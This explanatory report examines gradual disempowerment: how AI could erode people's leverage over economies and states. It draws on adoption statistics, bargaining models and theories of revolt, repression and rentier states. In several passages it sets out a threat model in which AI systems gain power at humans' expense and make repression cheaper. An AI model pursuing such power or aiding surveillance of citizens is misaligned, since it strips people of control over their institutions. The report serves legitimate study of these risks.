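# How people and countries slow to adopt AI could lose influence over their institutions, and what has protected such groups before

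## What would it mean for people to lose influence over their institutions?

Gradual disempowerment is a scenario in which artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people's part in running the economy, culture and the state, and people lose influence over them step by step, with no sudden takeover by machines or anyone else. Governments, employers and markets answer to people partly because they need something from them. Governments need taxes and soldiers, employers need labour, and shops need customers. This gives people leverage, meaning that they can get a better outcome from an institution because it would lose something if they refused, left or resisted. If AI can supply what the institution needs, their leverage shrinks, even if they keep all their legal rights.

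By the end of 2026 the strongest AI systems work as agents, meaning that a person sets a goal and the system carries out the steps. In software, agents write, debug and test code with little human input, and they can coordinate other agents on larger jobs. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, agents contributed to 83,000 proposed code changes in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026. US employment of software developers also rose, to a record of about 2.2 million in 2025, so the growth in agents' work has not yet meant fewer human jobs in that trade. Still, employers can now buy AI systems to do much of the work that once only people could do, and the scenario starts from there.

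### The frontier and the people outside it

The frontier is the most capable AI systems and the firms, states and users who build them or have early and full access to them. According to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), a handful of countries and companies build the most advanced systems, while many developing economies still lack the electricity, internet connections, data and skills to use AI well. Those outside the frontier are the countries, regions, occupations and individuals that adopt AI late, use it little, or use it only on terms that others set.

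Kenya is a country outside the frontier, where iAfrica reports that just 8.7% of working-age people used a generative AI product in early 2026. Rural Sub-Saharan Africa is an example of a region outside it. Nearly a third of schools there have no reliable electricity and more than two-thirds have no dependable internet, so even a free chatbot is not much use.

Ride-hailing drivers work with software all day, but they are an occupation outside the frontier because the platform sets the terms. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) lists ride-hailing and delivery among the businesses where AI adds to a platform's market power, and warns more generally that dominant firms can use AI to hold down wages and leave workers little room to bargain. The same report also gives an example of an individual, an invented city-dweller named Samuel, who welcomes the new AI cameras on his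 street for the promise of less traffic and faster ambulances. When people later hold a peaceful protest over living costs, the cameras are used to identify and track them.

Maya is a government minister in the same imaginary capital city as Samuel. Her country can buy chips, models and cloud services from a few leading economies and come to depend on them, or it can build its own, which it may not be able to afford. Her government is in a weak position when it buys AI, but in a strong one when it uses cameras to watch Samuel. So the same people can be "outside the frontier" in one relationship and inside it in another.

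The line does not follow national borders either. The United States leads the world in building frontier models, yet Microsoft put the share of working-age Americans who used generative AI at 31.3% in the first quarter of 2026, which ranked the country 21st. The United Arab Emirates came first with 70.1%. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) had already concluded that leadership in innovation and infrastructure does not by itself bring broad use. These figures count anyone who used such a product during the period, whether for one question or a full day's work, and they don't measure who has a say in how the systems behave. Most working-age Americans did not use generative AI that quarter, and most people who use it have no more control over the product than customers usually have.

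### The gradual disempowerment argument

The scenario got its name and its fullest statement in January 2025, when Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out a case in six claims. The same six authors presented a peer-reviewed version, *Position* (2025), that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning. In paraphrase, the claims are:

1. People take part in large systems such as economies and governments, and those systems shape everyone's future. At present they serve human wants fairly well, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
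2. Two things keep them in line: deliberate human acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
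5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one makes trouble in the others. Economic power buys policy, for example, and policy then generates more economic power.
6. If several systems drift far enough together, people end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

The opening claim is fairly modest. Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for the degree to which a system gives people what they want, and they explicitly do not claim that today's systems are just. *Gradual disempowerment*, a summary by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, acknowledges wars and pollution but says that, overall, people have come to live longer and become wealthier.

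Competition drives the process, and no step requires an AI system to disobey anyone. 80,000 Hours describes a financial firm whose AI trading system beats human traders, and politicians who win elections with the help of AI advisers. These early adopters feel successful rather than disempowered, so their rivals copy them. Later, a corporate board that tries to overrule its AI's advice may see the share price fall because the AI had the better strategy. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain about how likely any of this is.

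The claims about reliance depend on a distinction between explicit and implicit influence. People exert explicit influence through deliberate acts such as voting, striking, suing or boycotting. They have implicit influence simply because institutions depend on their work, taxes, spending or service, whether or not they think about politics. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate implicit influence with a cup of coffee. Farmers, hauliers and baristas supply the coffee because they want to earn, without anyone having to campaign for it, and the customer can pay mainly because she too does work that somebody values.

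This dependence is large in the United States. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what the economy produces, and payment for labour makes up about 60%. These shares overlap because they divide the same total in two ways, by spending and by income. So people, as buyers and workers, account for most of both demand and supply.

Labour's share has dropped by about 19% since its peak in 1960, according to a US Bureau of Labor Statistics series used in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026). The paper attributes the decline first to globalisation and automation and later to the rise of a few very large firms. Kulveit and colleagues call the 60% share remarkably stable for over a century, which is too strong on at least this official measure. The economy still depends heavily on people's work, but that dependence was already weakening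 before modern AI.

States also depend on people. A government needs officials to apply its laws, soldiers to carry out orders they could refuse, and most people to pay their taxes without being forced. In culture, an ideology spreads only if people adopt it, and one that ruins its followers tends to die out with them. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than elections, and that people underrate it because nobody has ever seen it absent.

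Explicit influence also depends on implicit influence. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and a boycott requires customers with money to withhold. People could keep the right to do either while strikes and boycotts gradually lost all effect. The "intelligence curse" is a similar worry about the state, which would have less reason to invest in people whose work it no longer needed.

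Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people lose their share of influence but still live well. Growth is strong, and people receive income through shares, government payments or a universal basic income, but a rising part of the economy serves ends that no human chose. Crime might fall and public services might improve. Elections would continue, but politicians would rely on AI for advice on what to legislate, how to draft it and even what the current law is. In absolute disempowerment, people lose the means to secure basic needs. AI-run businesses could outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even in an economy that appeared rich. A state that no longer needed its citizens could come to treat them as a nuisance to manage.

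### Income, influence and the way back

People can lose income, influence, or the ability to regain influence later. These losses can happen separately, but people who argue about AI and inequality often don't distinguish between them.

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 claims handlers. When they strike, payments stop within a day, so management listens. The insurer then installs an AI system that settles four claims in five. The company keeps all the handlers for the hard cases and raises their pay by 20%. They earn more but have lost influence, because a strike now holds up only one claim in five and management can wait it out. Ten years later, the union has withered, the insurer has stopped training new handlers, and nobody there can settle a claim without the system. If the handlers then want their influence back, the insurer will no longer depend on their work, and they will have no union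 able to organise a strike.

In an ordinary recession, workers can lose a lot of income without losing influence over their institutions. They keep their skills and their votes, and employers want them again when orders pick up.

Some recent economic models suggest that pay normally rises even as labour's share of income falls. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), the result depends on how easily firms can substitute AI for workers, measured by the elasticity of substitution. When this elasticity is above 1, more AI reduces labour's share because output grows faster than pay. Wages still rise unless the elasticity passes a second, higher threshold. The model's best estimate for the real economy falls between the two thresholds. If AI can substitute for workers perfectly, wages fall too.

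*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using data on twelve industrialised economies. It estimates that labour's share of income in all twelve is above the level that would maximise wages, so a technology that lowered the share would raise pay. The estimate assumes competitive markets, and the paper warns that democratic governments may become less stable if workers own little of the capital. Labour's share is only a rough measure of influence, but it does track how much an economy relies on people's work, and these models suggest that it can fall for years without wages falling.

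Redistribution can also leave people with high incomes but less influence over the state. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if citizens come to live on payments from the state instead of funding it through their taxes, the state gains economic leverage over them.

Kulveit and colleagues consider the scenario existential because people would have no way to recover. Societies have recovered from terrible losses of income and influence before, partly, they argue, because even brutal regimes needed people and tended to collapse when they failed to meet basic human needs. If AI took people's place, that limit on regimes might disappear.

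### Who loses first?

The paper treats humanity as one group, and is fairly open about doing so. It notes that much of the existing debate concerns AI concentrating power in a few human hands, and turns instead to the possibility that AI systems gain power at the expense of humans generally. That is reasonable for a paper about existential risk, but it mostly leaves out the order in which different people would lose influence, which will not happen to everyone at the same time.

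The paper's examples keep returning to particular groups. Its most vivid example of relative disempowerment is the Indigenous peoples of North America, whose art and cultural ties are in some ways richer than ever, partly thanks to modern tools, but who remain marginal within the states that surround them. They lost their influence to other humans. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* distinguishes three cases that the other paper leaves implicit: a few actors gain power while almost everyone else loses it, every actor loses power at once, as in an endless arms race, or humans as such lose influence.

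People may lose out to other people who use AI before they lose out to AI itself. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that humans will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete directly with autonomous AI. If so, people outside the frontier would lose out first. For example, a translator in Nairobi would lose clients to a translator in London with better software, some time before both lost clients to the software alone.

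But people in rich countries could also be the first to lose influence, because their institutions may stop needing them sooner. The World Bank estimates that generative AI puts 14.2% of jobs in high-income countries at risk of automation, compared with only 4.5% in low- and middle-income ones. A poorer country's government would still need its farmers and clerks, and would have to keep answering to them, even as the country itself lost influence abroad. Kulveit and colleagues raise a related possibility. If some countries forgo AI's economic benefits to protect their citizens' influence, the strongest economies might belong to the states whose populations have lost the most influence. Who loses influence first therefore depends largely on the institution.

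How long the losses last depends on whether countries that fall behind can still catch up. The World Bank hopes that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, provided that their governments act quickly on electricity, connectivity, skills and institutions. If so, the inequality is temporary, and countries behind the frontier can end it by catching up. The United Nations University's *Algorithm Divide* is more pessimistic, arguing that AI is removing the route by which poorer countries have developed. South Korea and China moved from farming and raw materials through light manufacturing to higher-value industry. They relied on cheap labour to get started, and automation is making that labour less valuable.

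That disagreement is about whether latecomers can catch up. Under the gradual disempowerment argument, they could catch up completely and still not recover their influence, because the people ahead of them were losing theirs too. We could tell these possibilities apart by looking at what happens to ordinary people at the frontier of AI adoption. If they keep their influence over employers and governments as AI takes over more of the work, then latecomers have something to catch up to, and their losses look like the familiar kind. If people at the frontier lose influence despite wide access to the best AI, then latecomers only lost theirs sooner.

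## Who is behind in using AI, and is the gap closing?

Microsoft regularly estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who use generative AI. Its newest estimates, reported by the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026), are 28.8% for the Global North and 16.2% for the Global South in the second quarter of 2026. The Global North here means wealthy industrialised countries such as the United States, Japan and South Korea. The Global South covers most of Africa and Latin America and parts of Asia.

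| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap (percentage points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in AI use between the Global North and South was 10.6 percentage points when Microsoft called it a widening divide, and it has since grown to 12.6. At both dates, a working-age person in the North was about 1.8 times as likely to use AI as one in the South. Use grew by 17% in the North and 15% in the South between those dates. In the latest quarter, it grew by a slightly larger percentage in the South, but the difference is too small to confirm from the rounded published figures.

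Both measures are legitimate, but a gap in points is hard to interpret while a technology is still spreading. Suppose two countries follow the same path, with 5%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 90% of people using AI in successive periods, but one starts a period late. The gap goes from 5 points to 15, 30, 30 and then 10, although the second country is always one period behind. So the gap in points would probably be growing now whether or not the South eventually caught up. The flat ratio is more discouraging, because a follower on the same path would see its usage rise as a share of the leader's once the leader's growth slowed.

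The South's share rose by 3.1 points in a little over a year. At that pace, it would take until late 2028 to reach 22.9%, the North's level in the first half of 2025. That would be a lag of more than three years.

The shares also don't show how many people are involved. The world average was 18.8%, much closer to the South's figure than to the North's, which implies that about four in five working-age people live in the South. About two-thirds of the world's AI users therefore live there too, even though a smaller share of people in these poorer countries use AI. These figures don't measure how much revenue those users bring to AI companies.

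### How Microsoft arrives at its figures

Microsoft can observe only a small part of the world's AI use directly, so it has to estimate the rest. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, describe the method, which multiplies three quantities and then corrects for people who use AI on both a computer and a phone:

AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a desktop device × adjustment for phones

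The first quantity comes from Windows computers whose owners let Microsoft collect usage data, including visits to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar sites. Many owners refuse, especially in parts of Europe. When a country's consent rate is below the world average, Microsoft blends its figure with the global one. If the consent rate is half the average, each figure counts for half. This lowers the figures for European countries with heavy AI use and low consent, so the North's lead may be somewhat larger than the published gap.

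Microsoft estimates the number of desktop devices per working-age person and converts it to a scale that starts at 0.1. Misra and colleagues added this floor because countries with very few computers would otherwise get unrealistically low results. The floor seems sensible, but values at the very bottom of the scale are therefore assumed rather than counted.

The phone adjustment assumes that people split their AI use between phones and computers the same way they split the rest of their internet use. Misra and colleagues admit that this is hard to check. The assumption matters most where people go online mainly by phone, which is often where good figures would be most useful.

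Data are also thin for Russia, Iran and parts of China, as Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns. Eight East African countries, including Ethiopia, Somalia and Uganda, had too little traffic to analyse separately, so Misra and colleagues gave them a single regional figure. It is believable that rich countries are ahead and that use is rising nearly everywhere, but a difference of one or two percentage points between two poor countries probably isn't worth discussing.

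### People who cannot use AI and people who don't

Microsoft also compares how many people have what they need to use AI. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, 90.1% of people in the Global North had internet access, compared with 65.7% in the Global South. For basic digital skills, the figures were 70.1% and 48.2%.

More than half of the proportional gap seems to come from people who are offline or lack basic digital skills. Dividing AI users by the number of people online gives shares of about 31% in the North and 23% in the South, a ratio of 1.3 instead of 1.8. Among people with basic digital skills, the ratio falls to about 1.2. These estimates are rough because the access figures are older and include children and pensioners, and because people with internet access also tend to be richer.

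The same figures show that people's reasons for not using AI must differ between regions. About 41% of non-users in the South have no internet access, compared with about 14% in the North. Among non-users who are online, some will have no use for a chatbot, distrust it or object to it. Others may be unable to afford much data, or may find that the chatbot is poor in their language. Microsoft's method can't separate these groups, so it would be wrong to assume that every non-user with a connection has chosen not to use AI.

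Many people do not use generative AI even where they have electricity and good access to the technology. In the United States, 33.0% of working-age people used it in the second quarter of 2026, and the country still ranked only 21st in the world, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese technology site's account of the same edition. About a year earlier, the US share was 26.3%, slightly above Jordan's 25.4% and Costa Rica's 25.1%. Misra and colleagues suggest that public attitudes, education, workplaces and regulation may hold some rich countries back, but they do not test these explanations.

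Someone who chooses not to use AI is in a different position from someone who can't. An accountant in Oslo who dislikes AI can change her mind next month. Until then, an AI company is missing a possible customer, which gives her a little leverage. A farmer in a village without electricity doesn't have that leverage, because he couldn't become a customer anyway. But if the accountant's clients come to expect the speed and price of competitors who use AI, she will still be free to refuse it but will lose income by doing so.

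### Income and the volume of use

Across countries, AI use follows income closely. Misra and colleagues rank countries by GDP per head and by the share of people using AI, and find a correlation of 0.83 between the two rankings, where 1 would be an exact match. The relationship flattens among rich countries, where the share of people using AI was mostly between 25% and 45% in the first half of 2025.

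Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instead measures how much each country uses Claude. Its usage index divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the working-age population. A score of 1 means the country uses Claude in proportion to its working-age population. In September 2025, Anthropic put Singapore at 4.6, Canada at 2.9, Indonesia at 0.36, India at 0.27 and Nigeria at 0.2. Per working-age person, Singapore used Claude 23 times as much as Nigeria. This isn't comparable with Microsoft's ratio of 1.8, which averages over whole regions, but it shows how large the differences in volume can be.

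Anthropic's January 2026 report, *Economic primitives*, estimates that a country with 1% higher GDP per head tends to have 0.7% higher Claude use per head. If that held across all income levels, a country with ten times another's GDP per head would use Claude about five times as much per head.

The report drew criticism within days. *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) objects to Anthropic's claim that GDP per head explains uneven adoption well. It also argues that the research doesn't really support a *Financial Times* headline about rich countries' greater use of AI deepening inequality.

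The correlation looks solid, since Microsoft also finds it with different data. The word "explains" is harder to defend, because rich countries also have more reliable power, more schooling, more office work and more people who can afford a subscription, and the correlation doesn't show which of these matters. Anthropic's index also measures only Claude use, so a country whose people mostly use ChatGPT or a Chinese model will score low however much AI it uses. Finally, data on how often people use a chatbot don't show what happened to their pay, so the headline needed other evidence.

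Anthropic's figures are more useful for tracking change. In them, low-use countries showed no sign of catching up between August and November 2025. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that the gap had widened a little by February, with the 20 countries with the highest use per head accounting for 48% of population-adjusted use, up from 45%.

US states, by contrast, were becoming more alike in their use of Claude. Their Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when every state has equal use per person, fell from 0.37 to 0.32 between August and November 2025. Anthropic estimated that states would reach roughly equal use within two to five years, compared with about half a century for important technologies to spread across the country in the past.

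The estimate comes from a simple model of what fraction of each state's distance from equal use, measured in logarithms, remains after three months. A fraction of 0.99 would match the slow spread of twentieth-century technologies, with half the distance still left after 17 years. Anthropic's first calculation gave about 0.77. That figure could overstate how fast states were catching up, because a state whose use was measured too low by chance in August would seem to catch up in November even if nothing had changed. When Anthropic used the mix of occupations in each state to correct for this, the fraction rose to between 0.86 and 0.89.

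Using data up to February 2026, Anthropic revised its forecast from 2–5 years to 5–9 years. That would still be fast by historical standards, but the forecast roughly doubled as soon as new data came in, so the next revision could easily be large too.

One likely reason that AI use is converging across American states but not across countries is that the states already share electricity, internet access, a common language and the same ways to pay. They differ mainly in the work people do, and AI is moving into more kinds of work. Better chatbots don't by themselves remove the barriers that some countries face, such as power cuts in rural Africa.

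### Differences within countries

AI use depends heavily on occupation. Coding and other computing or mathematical tasks made up 35% of conversations on Claude's consumer site in February 2026. The share of workers in computing and mathematical jobs accounts for nearly two-thirds of the variation in Claude use among US states. States with many workers in transport and warehousing tend to use Claude less, partly because a language model is more useful for writing code than for physical work.

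Education affects what people get from AI as well as how often they use it. Anthropic estimated how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand each user's request and Claude's answer. The two were closely correlated (above 0.92) across both countries and US states, so people who write at a higher level get answers at a higher level. Anthropic suggests that better-educated countries could gain more from AI even at the same rate of use, although a simple answer may be just what the user wanted. Coursework makes up the largest share of use in the countries with the lowest incomes, so people there are using AI partly to close the schooling gap.

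Early users may also have an advantage. People who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation. The difference was about 3 points after controlling for the type of task, and about 4 after also controlling for country, model and purpose. This evidence is weakened because Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded, and because the data leave out people who tried Claude, found it useless and left. But if even part of the difference comes from practice, free access alone won't remove latecomers' initial disadvantage.

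Older people's use of AI is harder to track. Misra and colleagues leave out everyone over 64, partly because an early Pew survey found that only 6% of Americans aged 65 and above had tried ChatGPT. This suits a study of the workforce, but it means the best-known international series can't show whether pensioners, who rely heavily on public services, are catching up or falling further behind as those services adopt AI.

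The language gap has shrunk most visibly. On a standard test of general knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 70% in English and 50% in Japanese in 2023. By August 2025, GPT-5's scores in the two languages were within two points of each other on a harder version of the test. Microsoft thinks better language support helped drive the rise in use in Asia. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the share of people using AI grew by 43% in South Korea, 36% in Thailand, 34% in Japan and 31% in Laos, compared with 20% in the Global North as a whole. So some countries in the South are gaining faster than its average suggests. Microsoft does not directly test language against other causes, however, and its data on the improvement cover 14 languages besides English, including Swahili and Yoruba but not most African languages.

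### Earlier technologies arrived everywhere

AI may still spread slowly, as earlier technologies did, even though a chatbot can become available in 150 countries on the day of its release. Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri's *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2013) helps explain why by separating two things that "adoption" usually covers. The adoption lag is the time between a technology's first use anywhere and its first use in a given country. Intensity of use is how widely and deeply the country uses the technology once it has arrived.

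Comin and Mestieri studied 25 technologies over two centuries. They assumed that the use of any one technology follows a curve of the same shape in every country. Adopting late shifts a country's curve to the right, and using the technology less even in the long run shifts it down. They fitted curves to the historical data to estimate each shift separately for each technology and country.

Comin and Mestieri found that adoption lags had shrunk, with newer inventions reaching poor countries much sooner after reaching rich ones than older inventions had. Over the same two centuries, however, poor countries used new technologies less and less intensively relative to rich countries. In a model of economic growth, these two patterns accounted for 80% of the divergence in income between rich and poor countries since 1820. In the version published in 2018, lags matter more for the nineteenth-century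 divergence and intensity of use matters more for the twentieth-century divergence.

The 80% figure depends on their growth model, and on technology causing income differences more than it results from them. Income can also drive technology use, since a rich country can afford more telephones. The historical pattern depends less on the model, and AI seems to fit it so far. The adoption lag is close to zero in most places, while Microsoft's user shares and Anthropic's index both show large differences in how intensively AI is used. Microsoft's measure probably misses some of these differences because it counts light and heavy users alike.

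### What could close the gap

Falling prices are the strongest reason to expect poorer users to catch up. In "AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology" (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. At that price, the cost of the AI itself is no longer much of an obstacle to asking a question, even for someone on a very low income.

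Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without asking the developer, are also close behind. Sebastian Raschka calculated in "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (2026) that the best of them trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. A country that can run such a model can keep using it without depending on an American company. But the largest open models are far too big for an ordinary laptop and need chips and steady power, so open weights most help countries that already have data centres or can rent them.

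The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* therefore recommends "small AI", meaning affordable tools that do a specific task and suit local languages and needs. It argues that most developing economies would gain more from adapting such tools than from building frontier models. A small model that identifies crop diseases from a photograph could be more useful to a farmer than an agent that writes software. But using AI also requires electricity, internet connections and skilled staff, which don't get 13 times cheaper each year.

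Cheap AI may quickly raise the number of users while leaving large differences in how much they use it. A clinic with four hours of electricity a day can use AI for only those four hours, however good the model is. People in firms with good data and trained staff can use each improvement sooner, so falling prices may help them most.

How much a three-month delay matters depends on what people use AI for. A student who wants help with algebra loses almost nothing by using a model that is three months old, but a software company may lose a contract to a rival with a better one. The frontier premium is the gap in usefulness between the best AI and the cheap or open alternatives. It can stay high in competitive work even as ordinary uses become almost free. Public comparisons also understate the distance to the frontier, because the leading laboratories have stronger, unreleased models that nobody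 outside them can use, even in rich countries.

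## Why do institutions answer to ordinary people, and how could AI change that?

Using AI late costs people influence when the other side of a bargain can do without them, or can do better with someone else. Economists' standard model of bargaining shows how this works for pay. Each side has a fallback, which is what it gets if they reach no agreement. If the two can produce more together than their fallbacks add up to, they divide the extra:

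Worker's pay = worker's fallback + worker's share × (joint output − worker's fallback − employer's fallback)

Suppose a worker and an employer produce 100 together. The employer could produce 40 without her, and she could produce 20 without the employer. Together they produce 40 more than they would apart. If they split that extra 40 equally, she gets 40 in total and the employer gets 60.

The employer then buys an AI system that could do much of her job, which raises the employer's fallback to 70. Agreement now adds only 10, so her pay falls to 25, even though she works as well as before and the employer may never switch the system on. If she starts using AI herself and joint output rises to 130, agreement adds 40 again and her pay returns to 40.

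| Situation | Joint output | Employer's fallback | Worker's fallback | Worker gets | Employer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Employer could use AI instead | 100 | 70 | 20 | 25 | 75 |
| Worker uses AI too | 130 | 70 | 20 | 40 | 90 |
| Employer's AI improves further | 130 | 110 | 20 | 20 | 110 |

If they split the gains equally, her pay is half of (joint output + her fallback − the employer's fallback). Each time the employer's fallback rises by a point, she has to add a point to joint output to keep the same pay. Once the employer's fallback reaches 110, which is joint output minus her own fallback, they have no gains left to divide. She then earns only her fallback, and her skill with AI no longer adds to her pay.

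A worker who doesn't use AI can lose her job well before that. Suppose she and the employer would produce 100 together, and she needs at least 20 to make the job worth taking. If the employer's only alternative is AI alone, which would earn it 70, the two can still agree on a wage. But if the employer has one vacancy and would earn 90 by hiring an AI user, it won't hire her, because it would earn at most 80 from her work.

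The example generously assumes that her fallback stays at 20. If other employers buy the same AI, their offers will fall too, and with a fallback of 10 even the AI user gets 35 instead of 40. Unemployment benefit or savings would raise her fallback. The example also assumes an equal split, but an employer whose AI negotiates better than hers might take more than half.

### Revolts, votes and repression

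Rulers also have fallback options if ordinary people refuse to cooperate, and for most of history people could make those options worse mainly by revolting. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argued in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that rich elites in nineteenth-century Europe feared revolution and had no other believable concession that would prevent it, so they gave the vote to people who would use it to tax them.

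A simple version of the argument appears in lectures by Acemoglu (2026), in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*. A small elite receives a share θ of all income. If citizens revolt they always win, and they take everything, but the fighting permanently destroys a share μ of what the economy can produce. Citizens have 1 − θ if they stay quiet and 1 − μ if they revolt. Revolt therefore pays when 1 − μ is greater than 1 − θ, which is the same as:

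θ > μ

If the elite takes 50% of income and a revolt would destroy 40%, citizens can raise their income from 50 to 60 by revolting. If a revolt would destroy 60%, they would end up with 40, so they are better off not revolting.

The elite could try to prevent the revolt by giving citizens 10, which would raise them to the 60 that revolt offers. If the elite is one person in ten, a flat tax of 25% shared equally among everyone would transfer this amount (ignoring the costs of taxation). But citizens can organise only occasionally, perhaps in a recession or after a lost war, and once that moment passes, the elite has no reason to keep paying. Citizens can foresee this. A revolt would give them 60 every year, while accepting the transfer would give them 60 this year and 50 in most later years. They therefore revolt unless the elite offers something harder to withdraw. The vote is harder to withdraw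 because it lets citizens set taxes even in years when they cannot organise.

The British record fits this quite well. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the voting reform passed in 1832, told parliament that its purpose was "to prevent the necessity of revolution" and that nobody opposed universal suffrage more than he did. Riots broke out in Hyde Park in July 1866, a year before the next reform raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% by 1927.

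Germany's elite created a welfare state and kept control of politics until 1919, even though the country had the largest left-wing party in Europe and a strong labour movement. Acemoglu and Robinson explain this by how often workers could threaten the elite. German workers were organised enough to do so regularly, so they could expect welfare payments to continue. British workers were less organised and could not rely on having another chance, so only the vote would satisfy them.

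Some economists instead think factions within the elite widened the vote for their own purposes, for example because buying the support of a small electorate had become expensive. Others think industrialists wanted an educated workforce and found that mass democracy helped to provide it. Acemoglu describes the evidence for the revolution theory as supportive but far from complete. The theories lead to different expectations about AI. If elites shared power because they needed skilled workers, AI that replaces those workers would remove that reason. The revolution theory doesn't depend on elites needing people's work. Citizens whom no employer needed could still revolt, and they would have less income to lose by trying.

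### What AI does to the threat of revolt

If AI sends more income to the owners of capital, θ goes up. Suppose the elite's share rises from 50% to 70% while a revolt would still destroy 40% of total income. Citizens could now double their income by revolting, from 30 to 60. To prevent a revolt, the elite would have to give up 30 of its 70, or 43% of its income, compared with 20% before.

The elite can also repress, which in Acemoglu's model costs everyone a share κ of their income. In this example, the elite prefers repression to transfers if κ is below 20% at the lower level of inequality and below 43% at the higher one. Greater inequality therefore makes both revolt and repression more tempting. In the model, democracy emerges at moderate levels of inequality, because citizens in very equal societies have little to gain from revolt and the elite in very unequal ones prefers to repress.

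AI probably lowers κ, because it can replace many of the informers, censors and soldiers that repression has needed. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect states with advanced AI to spot nearly all major threats to their power, and they think cheap autonomous drones could make armed uprisings hopeless. They also mention the ancient shift from bronze to iron weapons as a precedent. Bronze was scarce, so bronze weapons let a small class of charioteers dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, and power and income became more evenly spread.

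Feldstein and Joshi (2026) report in *The Disruptive Politics of AI* that the average country's score for digital repression rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. They say AI helps security forces sift messages, bank records and drone footage faster, and that falling prices have brought these methods within reach of poorer governments. Their index also counts internet shutdowns and ordinary censorship, so it can't show how much of the rise is due to AI. They also note that young protesters in Nepal and Bangladesh used smartphones and social media to help force their leaders from office. This is decent evidence that digital surveillance hasn't yet made revolt impossible, though some governments are better equipped than those two were.

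AI could raise or lower μ, the damage a revolt would do. An economy run largely by AI might keep working after its managers fled. But if a country rents its AI from abroad, the supplier could cut off a revolutionary government, leaving citizens with very little to take over. People in countries behind the AI frontier may therefore gain less from revolt than people in a country that owns its data centres.

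AI could also change how often citizens can organise. Frequent threats brought welfare payments in Germany, while rarer ones brought the vote in Britain. If surveillance stopped citizens from ever organising, the elite would have no reason to offer either.

People who already have the vote are safer, but elites sometimes take it back. In *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001), Acemoglu and Robinson add coups to their model and find that they are most likely where inequality is high, because democracy then costs the rich most in taxes. Argentina made male suffrage effective in 1912, lost democracy to coups in 1930, 1955 and 1976, and restored it for the third time in 1983. Coups have always needed soldiers willing to take part, and automated forces could reduce that need.

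### Taxes, oil and the rentier state

People who object to a tax can work less, hide income or vote for someone else, so a state that relies on taxing their work has to give them something in return. A rentier state, which gets most of its revenue from sources such as oil, depends much less on taxpayers. Its rulers can keep taxes low, pay their supporters and ignore everyone else. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies might be in a similar position, so the record of oil states is the closest available evidence of how it would behave.

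Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviewed hundreds of studies and concluded that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. One work he covers combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil had a sizeable negative effect on democracy. Between 1960 and 2008, no country with more oil and gas income per head than Mexico successfully moved from dictatorship to democracy. The effect on existing democracies is much less clear. Some studies find that oil makes them more stable, others find no effect, and a few find that it harms only those with weak institutions.

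In the main challenge, *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) objected that oil-rich and oil-poor countries differ in many lasting ways, so researchers who compare them can mistake an older difference for an effect of oil. They instead followed each country over time, with data going back as far as 1800. Countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on natural resources, and in many tests they became more democratic.

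Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, applied the same statistical model to the same data but allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980. They also found no strong evidence of an oil curse before then, but found that oil strongly inhibited democratisation afterwards. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so more than twice as often as the oil producers.

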